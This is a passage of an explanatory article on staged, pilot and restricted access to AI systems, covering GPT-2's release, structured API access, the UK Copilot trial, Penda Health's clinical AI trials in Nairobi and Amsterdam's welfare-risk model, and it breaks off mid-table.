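# Staged and trial access to AI systems before full deployment: effects on harm

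## What staged access is and whose risk it changes

Staged access means letting a limited group use an AI system before, or instead of, the general public. Full deployment makes the system available to anyone who meets the ordinary terms of use. Staged access in AI goes back to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in steps because it feared people would misuse it. Developers have since used the practice for chatbots, browser assistants and models that can find weaknesses in other people's software, and clinics, ministries and city governments have run their own trials.

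Developers usually stage access out of caution. If something goes wrong, it affects fewer people, and the developer can fix it before everyone else gets access. That is often true, but it doesn't account for people outside the trial whom the system can still hurt, or people who would have been better off with the system sooner.

### The forms it takes

A *pilot* is a time-limited trial of an AI system inside one organisation, on its real work, such as the UK government's trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant among civil servants. A *limited preview* gives early access to a capped number of users who choose to join, usually with warnings. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 1,000 volunteers access to Claude for Chrome, which lets Claude act inside a web browser. A *restricted release* gives access only to organisations the developer has selected, because others could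 misuse the model. The best-known case today is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to software defenders in 2026.

*Trusted access* is a standing programme that gives verified users abilities the developer blocks for everyone else. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) mentions an early example, a Google image service that can recognise the faces of a set of celebrities, but only for users Google allows. In a *gradual rollout*, the developer releases the system to a growing share of ordinary users, who may not know that they are getting it early. OpenAI tried its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on a small share of users before releasing it to the rest.

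Releases also differ in how much of the system people get, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts them by this into six levels. At the most closed level, nobody outside the developer can use the system. In gradual or staged release, the developer releases the system in steps over a set period. With hosted access, people use the system through a website or app that the developer runs. With access through an application programming interface (API), users' own programs can call the model, which stays on the developer's servers. Downloadable systems come as files that users run themselves, and fully open systems also include everything else, including the training data. At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, the developer also chooses whether to gate access by selecting who gets it or to open it to the public.

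Most staged access today falls outside the level that Solaiman calls staged. Pilots and limited previews are usually gated hosted access, and restricted releases and trusted access are gated access through an app or an API. A gradual rollout is hosted access that expands from a small part of the public to everyone, without vetting. GPT-2's release does belong to the staged level, though each stage was a download.

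The level of access matters for harm because it determines whether the developer can revoke it. A company that hosts its model can close a user's account, but it cannot recall model files once it has released them. Solaiman points out that a company also cannot fully monitor whether people it approved pass on files or passwords. In 2022, Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the model's files later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

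### Whose risk changes

The developer could lose money and reputation if the system does damage, and starting small limits that loss. Participants, the people or organisations that use the system during the trial, are the first to encounter its faults. Everyone else the trial affects is a third party, and third parties come to be affected in quite different ways.

Participants act on some people outside the trial, such as a clinician's patients or a caseworker's benefit claimants, who bear the consequences of the system's errors. Others outside the trial are defenders who guard a network or maintain software, and who would have used the system for protection had the developer chosen them. Still others are bystanders with no tie to the trial, such as a company whose servers an AI agent attacks during a test, or someone who receives a fraudulent email that a participant wrote with the model.

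Ordinary product testing reasonably focuses on users rather than bystanders. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, notes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that pre-release checks such as crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys are standard for products whose main risk is to the consumer. It argues that such checks are not an adequate framework for AI. Unlike a toy in a warehouse, a capable model can do damage before release, while only its developer is using it.

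### Four effects on harm

Staged access most obviously reduces harm by exposing fewer people. If a fault hurts a fixed share of users, a trial of 1,000 people produces one ten-thousandth of the injuries that a release to 10 million would. This works best for harm that falls on users one at a time, such as bad advice. It works less well where one user can hurt many, because a single malicious participant or stolen login may be enough. In those cases, who takes part matters more than how many. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) drew on working groups, a survey and interviews to map kinds of risk against levels of access in *How Does Access Impact Risk?* It concluded that the risk of malicious use rises as access widens, while the risk of reinforcing bias fluctuates.

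Even when staged access reduces the total number of injuries, some people are still injured. Early participants take that risk on behalf of everyone who comes later. Volunteers in a preview have at least agreed to it, but patients at a pilot clinic may not have.

Trials also let the developer find and fix faults. OpenAI (2024) gave this reason for releasing systems in steps in its comment to a US government consultation: "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." Harm during the trial makes the system safer for later users, provided that someone reports it and the developer acts. Later users don't all benefit equally, though. Solaiman notes that the fewer perspectives go into a system's development, the more likely it is to work worse for some groups than for others, and the same should hold for trials. If the participants are all office workers writing English, the remaining faults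 will tend to affect other people using other languages, who then start using the system after a trial that seemed to show it was safe.

When a model can find vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software that an attacker could exploit, developers aim to give defenders a *head start*, a period in which they have a capability that attackers do not yet have. In a 2024 comment, OpenAI proposed giving critical infrastructure providers early access to models for this purpose. It compared the proposal with responsible disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a vulnerability keeps quiet about it for a while so that defenders can repair it with a patch.

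How early access affects defenders who don't receive it depends on which organisations the developer chooses. Organisations that maintain widely used software can release patches that protect everyone who uses it. Organisations that only guard their own networks become harder to attack, which leaves those without access as easier targets once attackers obtain similar models. Total harm could fall in either case, but in the second, the organisations without access would suffer a larger share of what remains.

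Finally, staged access deprives the people who have to wait of whatever good the system would have done them, and it may give a participant months of advantage over a competitor. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay on the blog AI Futures Notes, argues that longer delays also concentrate power in the company. A company that keeps its newest model from the public normally goes on using it internally, including to build the next one, so a longer delay widens the gap between what the company has and what the rest of society can see, study and prepare for. The essay tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Its author guesses that giving the model to a few selected partners misses most of the benefits of public release.

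The essay rates delay as good against misuse over the near term, unclear over the medium term and probably bad over the long term, because without it a wider range of defenders would have learned to live with each new model, and because a sudden jump in what the public can use is dangerous in itself. It grants that the best defence for some years might be to keep public models well behind the newest ones, to give defenders the largest possible lead. That would take discipline and a lot of money. These forecasts have no data behind them yet, but it is hard to dispute that each month of head start for the selected group is a month of waiting for everyone else.

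### What a small trial can and cannot detect

How much a trial teaches depends heavily on its size, and the arithmetic is less kind than intuition suggests. Let $p$ be the chance that the system harms a given user during the trial, and $n$ the number of users. If cases arise independently, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Take a harm that strikes 1 user in 100,000.

| Users | Chance of at least one case | Expected cases |
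|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 10 million | practically certain | 100 |

A small trial is likely to reveal common harms but miss rare ones. If a system harms 1 user in 100,000, a trial of 1,000 users has a 99% chance of finding no cases, yet full deployment to 10 million people would harm about 100 of them. If the system harms 1 user in 100, the same trial should produce about 10 cases, and the chance that it produces none is about 1 in 23,000.

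If a trial with $n$ users produces no cases of a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. At that rate, a trial would have about a 5% chance of finding no cases. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $p \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 users, the rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 cases among 10 million users.

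These figures are optimistic because they assume that participants resemble later users and that somebody notices every case and traces it to the system. If only one case in ten comes to light, the chance that the trial of 100,000 shows the harm falls from 63% to 10%. Volunteers who have read a page of warnings may also be more careful than later users. The calculation hardly applies to deliberate misuse, because a developer that vets its customers has tried to exclude the people whose behaviour it would need to observe. Enlarging the trial improves detection but leads to more injuries during the trial, a trade-off that economists have also modelled formally.

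### GPT-2: nine months in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, and it could continue a prompt with paragraphs that often read as if a person had written them. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that people might use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (emails that trick people into giving away passwords or money). The company withheld the full model and published a much smaller one, though it wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped at least to limit who would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss it.

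OpenAI released the model in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts: 124 million in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The first version was 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. Anyone could download each version once it was released, so the staging limited how capable a model the public had, not who could use it. The limited group of four research partners, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, studied the largest models before their release.

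Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI watched for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They divided possible abusers into unskilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state hackers. On the forums they found discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who showed little technical understanding, and it had declined by mid-May. They found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse.

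That result should be read as cautiously as a trial that finds no problems. Solaiman and colleagues say they could observe the two less skilled groups far better than the third, and that their findings do not rule out misuse by criminal organisations or states. When OpenAI released the last model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" over the nine months and added that it could not be aware of all threats.

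The partners' work showed OpenAI what each increase in model size would add. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small gain from the last step made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. But the Middlebury group, which studies extremism, showed that further training on extremist writing could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, though the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or more.

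By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some chose not to publish their versions. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to but changed his mind after discussions with researchers. Two master's students at Brown University did publish. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that they had no previous experience in language modelling and that their model closely matched the original on most tests. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They reasoned that if two students could do this, many others could too, and that defenders needed such models to recognise machine-written text. According to Brown University, the students' training data was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month in 2023.

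In August 2019, students released a model roughly as strong as the full GPT-2, about three months before OpenAI released its own. OpenAI therefore controlled only about six months of the nine-month delay. It continued with its staged release anyway, partly to give the field a complete example of one. The episode cannot show that staging prevented harm, because no harm came to light at any stage, either before or after the students' release. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth abusing.

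GPT-2's staged release showed how much the method depends on other developers' restraint. Several developers copied it, including the makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, who withheld their large versions for a time. None of them could make the others do the same. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers to examine GPT-2 and two later attempts to control how the field shares its work. He finds that such controls are insecure in a science built on open publication.

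### From files to interfaces

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a far more capable successor, through an API. The model stayed on the company's servers, and approved customers could use it, at first in a private test. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, the models were too large for most organisations to run themselves, and the company could respond to misuse, which it could not do after handing out the model files. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live, asking among other things how open-ended it was and who would use it. OpenAI withdrew access from applications used for harassment, spam or deception.

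Shevlane named the general approach *structured access*, meaning a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. It needs two kinds of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the system. They can be built into the software, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, or they can be procedural, as when the developer turns away customers who want medical diagnoses. Controls on modification and reproduction keep the user from removing the use controls or building a copy without them.

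The argument for staged access starts from the fact that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Shevlane argues that withholding part of the information works badly because no partial release permits only the good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive replies from their chatbot DialoGPT published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute online could use the model fully, and the rest could not use it at all. With an interface, people can use the model while the developer keeps the information and can withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

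OpenAI's 2024 comment reports that the company and Microsoft found state-backed hacking groups using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. OpenAI could not have done this if the groups had been running the models on their own machines. The models were already available to the public, so the case is evidence for developers keeping the model files, and only indirectly for starting with few users. Shevlane concedes that commercial motives also favoured the API. Some object that structured access centralises power in developers' hands. He answers that developers could let other bodies make decisions about access, or governments could regulate developers.

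### The case that staging adds little

The term "staged release" became ambiguous once developers started providing access to models through interfaces. *Staged release*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three things it might now mean: releasing a weaker version first, starting with few users, or initially leaving out some functions, such as fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further on their own data.

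The post is sceptical of all three as protection against misuse. It argues that staging is unnecessary if a developer tests a new model thoroughly enough to bring out any dangerous ability, leaves a margin in case the tests fell short, makes the model hard to trick, and monitors what users ask of it, because a slow start would then catch little else. It adds that new models can rarely do much more than those already available, so there is seldom a large jump in ability to soften.

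The post replies that no developer yet does all of this very well. The worse a company is at assessing risk before release and blocking misuse afterwards, the more it needs a period in which only a few people can exploit its mistakes. The post tentatively suggests that developers launch their most capable models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model carry out long tasks by itself), or offer these first to trusted users or to a group small enough to monitor closely. It adds that staging will probably matter more once a fairly small advance could enable catastrophic misuse.

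One of the premises is out of date, since the post was written before the restricted releases of 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model from the public for months because of what it could do to other people's software. The conditional part holds up better, and it gives a test for any particular case, which is whether a small initial release would catch problems that the developer's own checks would miss. For misuse, it may sometimes catch nothing more. But filters against malicious requests don't prevent accidents, such as a patient being harmed because a clinician asked an honest question and got a wrong answer.

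## Two workplace pilots: Copilot in the UK government and AI Consult in Nairobi clinics

Whether a workplace pilot reveals an AI's mistakes depends on what the employer measures. In late 2024 the UK government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants and mostly asked them whether they liked it and how much time it saved. Early in 2025 Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave half its clinicians a tool that checks their notes for mistakes, and independent doctors then looked for errors in both groups' work.

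### Twenty-six minutes a day

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds a language model to Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It can draft a document, summarise a meeting or answer questions using the files its user can open. The Government Digital Service (GDS) organised a trial of Copilot in 12 UK government organisations, including the tax authority, the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions, from 30 September to 31 December 2024. None of them had previously tried Copilot with more than 300 licences. GDS published the results in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

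GDS set out to measure the tool's value, which it defined as efficiency, task completion and user satisfaction. It took usage figures from Microsoft's dashboard, held five focus groups, collected success stories from departments and surveyed users towards the end of the pilot. It received 7,115 replies, from just over a third of licence holders. The survey went only to Copilot users, so it has no comparison group.

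Users estimated their daily time savings by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS used the middle of each range, except the top one, which it counted as 60 minutes. The average was 26 minutes a day, or 13 days over a working year. Only 17% of users noticed no clear saving, and 82% did not want to go back to working without Copilot.

Self-reported savings are weak evidence. Users had to compare their actual day with a guess at how it would have gone without Copilot, and those who enjoyed the tool had more reason to fill in the survey. If someone saves ten minutes by sending an unchecked draft and a colleague spends twenty correcting it, the survey still records a saving of ten minutes. GDS advised readers to consider the figures alongside research on how reliable such estimates are, and it could not establish how staff had used the time they reported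 saving.

### Checking the estimates

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, ran its own evaluation of its 1,000 licences and published the full account in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) presented the evaluation as an examination of risks as well as benefits. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The department asked everyone with a licence to keep a diary for one week in November, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. It received 300 usable diaries covering 1,424 tasks.

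The department then corrected the estimates. It counted time spent on a task as a loss if someone threw away Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. The average saving on a data analysis task fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. GDS did not describe a similar correction to its 26-minute figure.

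The department's usage figures also make the 26-minute estimate look high. Its licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions each over the pilot, or just over one per working day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to save 26 minutes a day. One department may not be typical, but 39% of GDS survey respondents used Copilot several times a day, which suggests that keen users were more likely to reply. The 26 minutes is probably better read as the respondents' estimate than as an average for all 20,000 participants.

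The department also watched 11 people work, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst scored the results for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 | 21 |
| PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5 | 11 | 19 |
| Summarising reports | 4 | 2.5 | 13 | 42 |
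| Writing an email | 4.3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Each score averages only two or three people, so differences in skill could explain any of them, and the department warned against relying on them. Still, the slide task shows why speed alone is a poor measure. Copilot users finished nearly eight minutes sooner but less accurately, and someone would have to find and correct the mistakes. On data analysis, users reported saving time in their diaries, but observed users took longer and did worse.

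The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings made anyone more productive. It had collected little data on this because measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement.

### Errors, files and the public

The department did ask diary keepers whether they had encountered "false or misleading information presented as fact", and 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% didn't know. Most of the others left the question blank. Among those who answered yes or no, about a third said they had seen false or misleading output.

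This figure counts people who noticed false information, so it is weak evidence of how often Copilot was wrong. The department asked about false information only once, for the whole pilot, although it asked about usefulness, satisfaction and checking for every task. It therefore cannot calculate what share of outputs contained errors, or determine how serious the errors were or whether any reached another person. It also cannot tell whether the 43% who reported no false information had seen none or had failed to recognise it.

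An evaluator has to check a sample of outputs against the facts to find errors that users don't notice. A larger survey would still miss these errors, because users can only report the ones they notice.

Interviewees said they regularly checked Copilot's work, but some were less thorough if they did not plan to share the result. For about half the emails they wrote with Copilot, people spent less time checking than they would have without it. The drafts may have contained fewer mistakes, or people may have trusted them too much.

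The cross-government survey covered familiarity with AI, usage, effectiveness, time saved, demographics and how people would feel about losing Copilot. Errors were not among the listed topics, so concerns about accuracy came up only in open comments and focus groups. One participant from human resources worried that mistakes in grievance handling and performance evaluations could lead to "reputational risks", though a mistake in handling a grievance would presumably do more harm to the employee who raised it.

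Data exposure was another known risk. Copilot can search any file its user has permission to open, including files the user should not have access to. For example, a folder of personnel records might have been shared too widely years ago without anyone finding it, and Copilot could bring up those records while answering an unrelated question. GDS therefore warned organisations to put their information management in order, but it did not publish how often Copilot brought up such files. Most organisations left Copilot's internet access off, which is the default, so it relied on internal data.

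In the Department for Business and Trade, some users had not read the security guidance or thought it irrelevant to their jobs. Others confused Copilot with Copilot Chat, a separate chatbot that the department considered less suitable for government information. Colleagues outside the pilot knew even less, and one person asked whether Copilot was listening in the background. This was a reasonable question, because transcribing and summarising meetings was the most common use recorded in the diaries, and meetings may well include people without a licence. No interviewee mentioned breaking the rules, but people may be reluctant to admit that to their employer.

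The trial included caseworkers and other staff who deal with the public. Microsoft quotes a work coach at the Department for Work and Pensions who used Copilot to help a self-employed customer. Neither evaluation collected information from the people these staff served. If Copilot had misstated a rule and the work coach had repeated it, the customer might have lost money without either of them knowing why, and the trial would still have recorded that Copilot saved a few minutes.

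### What followed the Copilot trial

The government reported the trial's results to Parliament in a written statement, *AI in Government* (2025), on 2 June 2025, the day GDS published them. The statement called the trial a landmark and its methodology robust. GDS had listed several limits, such as the Christmas holidays cutting into the final month, but held that they did not change its positive findings about Copilot's value. It did not recommend that departments buy the tool.

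The Department for Business and Trade said that its findings would inform internal recommendations and left value for money to a separate assessment. Users lost their licences when the pilot ended, and some found it hard to readjust, especially people with disabilities. During the trial, one user with a hearing disability had been able to relax in meetings, knowing that Copilot would catch what they missed. Losing a useful tool is an easily overlooked harm of time-limited pilots, and it most affects the people who gained most.

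Microsoft promoted the 26 minutes as "less time on admin, more time delivering what matters", although GDS had said it could not identify how people used the time.

### How Penda introduced AI Consult

Clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a one-year internship, provide much of the primary care in Kenya. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, and its clinical officers treat everything from chest infections to pregnancies. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool Penda built to check the officers' decisions.

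Penda began in February 2024 with a version of AI Consult that gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Its quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that had enough information to judge. By the rule of three, the true rate of unsafe advice could still have been as high as about 3%, which would be 12,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. Clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

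The next version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends what they have written to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions that include a summary of relevant clinical guidelines and details of Penda's setting. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, and yellow means advice that the clinician may open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes the decision.

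From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Some clinicians left before the start, so the study compared 57 who had the tool with 49 who did not. For the group without it, the software ran in what Penda calls *shadow mode*. It analysed their notes and stored its alerts without displaying them, so the researchers could see what the tool would have flagged.

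In the first month, Penda found problems that testing had missed. With many clinicians using the tool at once, its answers arrived too slowly to be useful, so Penda rewrote part of the software. Clinicians were also leaving many red alerts unresolved, so Penda started coaching them and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell from 35–40% to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the other group.

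Staged access worked as intended here, but patients in the first month received much less of the benefit while Penda learned how to make the tool work. Treatment errors were only 4% less common with the tool in that month, a difference that could be due to chance, compared with 13% less common afterwards.

### Who judged the errors

The researchers randomly selected 5,666 visits, removed identifying details and gave the records to 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya. The doctors did not know that the visits came from a study of AI. They scored the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

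Those are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that avoiding one error took about 18 visits for diagnosis and 14 for treatment. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from 57% to 49%. By this strict standard, about half of patients still received treatment with a meaningful error, even with AI Consult.

Two doctors scoring the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. This mostly adds noise, which is more likely to hide a difference than to create one. A more serious weakness of the study is that the doctors judged written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. Some of the apparent improvement in care may reflect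 better notes. AI models that scored the same records found even larger gains. The researchers suggest a similar explanation, since the tool is itself an AI model judging what clinicians write.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients can also be poor judges of treatment. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, probably because they had wanted medicines and received them.

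The study's headline figure is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Visits took longer with AI Consult, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. In a busy clinic, this may mean longer waits for other patients.

### Twelve safety reports

Penda already had a system through which any employee could report a possible harm or a near miss. During the study, staff filed 12 reports, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other. Reviewers checked the stored alerts for each case and found none in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. In three cases in each group, they judged that an alert might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and acted on it.

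Two of those six patients died. One was an infant in the AI group with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen them. The other patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, was in the group without the tool. AI Consult generated red alerts about the heart and lungs in shadow mode, where the clinician could not see them.

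The second death is a hard case for anyone designing a pilot. In shadow mode, the system produced a warning that might have saved the young adult, but the study's design hid it from the clinician. The patient was no worse off than if the pilot had never existed, and Penda did not yet know whether the alerts did more good than harm, which would have been difficult to find out without a comparison group. A safety team reading the hidden alerts as they arrived could have acted on the most urgent ones, though this would have weakened the comparison somewhat.

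Twelve reports from nearly 40,000 visits is about one in 3,300, a rate that reflects the reporting system as much as the care. A later trial at the same clinics followed its patients for 14 days and recorded 33 hospitalisations and deaths among about 9,700 people, or one in 294. The two figures measure different things, since staff can report a near miss and a patient can go to hospital without anyone having made a mistake. Still, the gap suggests that voluntary reports miss much of what happens to patients after they leave.

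### Consent and OpenAI's part

Patients did not consent specifically to AI Consult. Penda's general consent form covers research on anonymised data and follow-up calls, and the study included only visits by patients who had agreed to it, about 78% of those eligible. The ethics committee did not require further consent because the rollout was going ahead anyway and the researchers used only data that Penda routinely collected. Whether AI checked a patient's treatment depended on which clinician they saw, not on whether they had agreed to the form. The clinicians gave written consent to answer a survey.

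OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, chose the doctors who scored the records and took part in the analysis. Several of its employees are co-authors, and it has since cited the result when presenting its healthcare products. Random assignment and blind scoring limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have biased the comparison, and the paper openly discusses the deaths and the weak results for patients. But OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result and helped decide what counted as an error and how to present the findings, which is a good reason to want a trial it did not fund.

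### The randomised trial

That trial began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and published the results in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They again assigned clinicians at random, but this time asked each patient for written consent before the visit, and 322 declined. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Penda staff, including the first study's lead author, were again among the authors.

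The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, including deaths and unresolved symptoms, rather than errors in the notes. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. Clinics contributed very unequally to the two groups, with one supplying 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have helped a little or made no difference.

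In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, trial co-author Bilal Mateen estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Because treatment failure is rare in primary care, even a carefully designed pilot with thousands of patients can be too small to show whether the tool reduces it. As in the first study, reviewers found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the AI group. The reviewers were a panel of Kenyan family doctors, and they too worked from the written record. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, unlike in the earlier study, where they took three minutes longer with the AI tool.

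None of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths appeared to result from the tool. Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe in their abstract but are rightly more careful in their discussion, where they say that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that finding no difference does not prove the groups were equally safe.

### When staff are the safeguard

Both pilots relied on employees to catch the AI's mistakes, and the Nairobi trial tested how well that works. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully or partly in 77% of the 1,000 cases, and the experts judged the clinicians' choice unjustified in 72%. Since the experts considered more than nine in ten pieces of advice acceptable, in most of these cases clinicians probably failed to act fully on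 good advice.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, probably Penda's, in which the AI made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits, most commonly for inappropriate medicines. Clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 59% of those cases, or about one visit in 22. The study found no patient who was harmed as a result. A wrong prescription often does no lasting damage, but this depends partly on luck, and across 400,000 visits a year some patients would probably be harmed.

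Penda gave clinicians a reason to follow the tool by comparing them on how many red alerts they left unresolved. This should reduce harm while the alerts are mostly right, but it also makes it harder for a clinician to overrule one that is wrong. Penda's managers could at least see the alerts and how clinicians responded. UK civil servants had to catch Copilot's errors with uneven guidance, and their employers had no comparable record of what they missed.

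The employer pays for the tool and may have to answer for its mistakes, but it keeps any time or money saved. Patients took on risk but stood to gain better care, and in the later trial they could refuse. Members of the public dealing with civil servants during the Copilot trial might have had faster service, if staff used the saved time that way. The Department for Business and Trade had a disclaimer for staff to add to AI-supported work to warn recipients, but nobody interviewed mentioned needing to use it.

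## Two public-service pilots: Amsterdam's welfare check and New York's business chatbot

Before a city tries out an AI system on its residents, it can set a *stopping rule* by deciding what result would end the trial and who would end it. In 2023 Amsterdam tested a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, and dropped it because the city could not show that the model treated people equally. New York launched a chatbot for business owners the same year. Within six months journalists had shown that it was telling employers they could break the law, but the city kept it online for nearly two more years.

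### What Smart Check did

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can refer it to the city's investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or, in some cases, visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payments can stall during the investigation. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, concedes that in those cases the city has "wrongly harassed people".

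The Dutch had reason to be wary of automating welfare checks. Their national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over it in 2021.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model would take over the caseworker's first review of welfare applications. The city hoped it would send fewer people to investigators, and that a higher share of those it sent would have real errors in their applications. The city also projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

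Much of what outsiders know about the project comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The story appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the statistics are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city shared its code at Lighthouse's request. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse's tests itself and returned the totals. It could not reproduce all of its earlier numbers exactly, but the results were much the same.

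Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, including their assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates its score largely by adding up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff can see which inputs raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

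The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. If earlier staff had been too quick to suspect some group, the model could reproduce that bias. The examples were also unrepresentative, because they covered only people somebody had already decided to investigate. More than half carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

### Counting wrong flags

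To test the model for bias, the city had to choose how to measure it. Lighthouse calculated several measures for the first version of Smart Check.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
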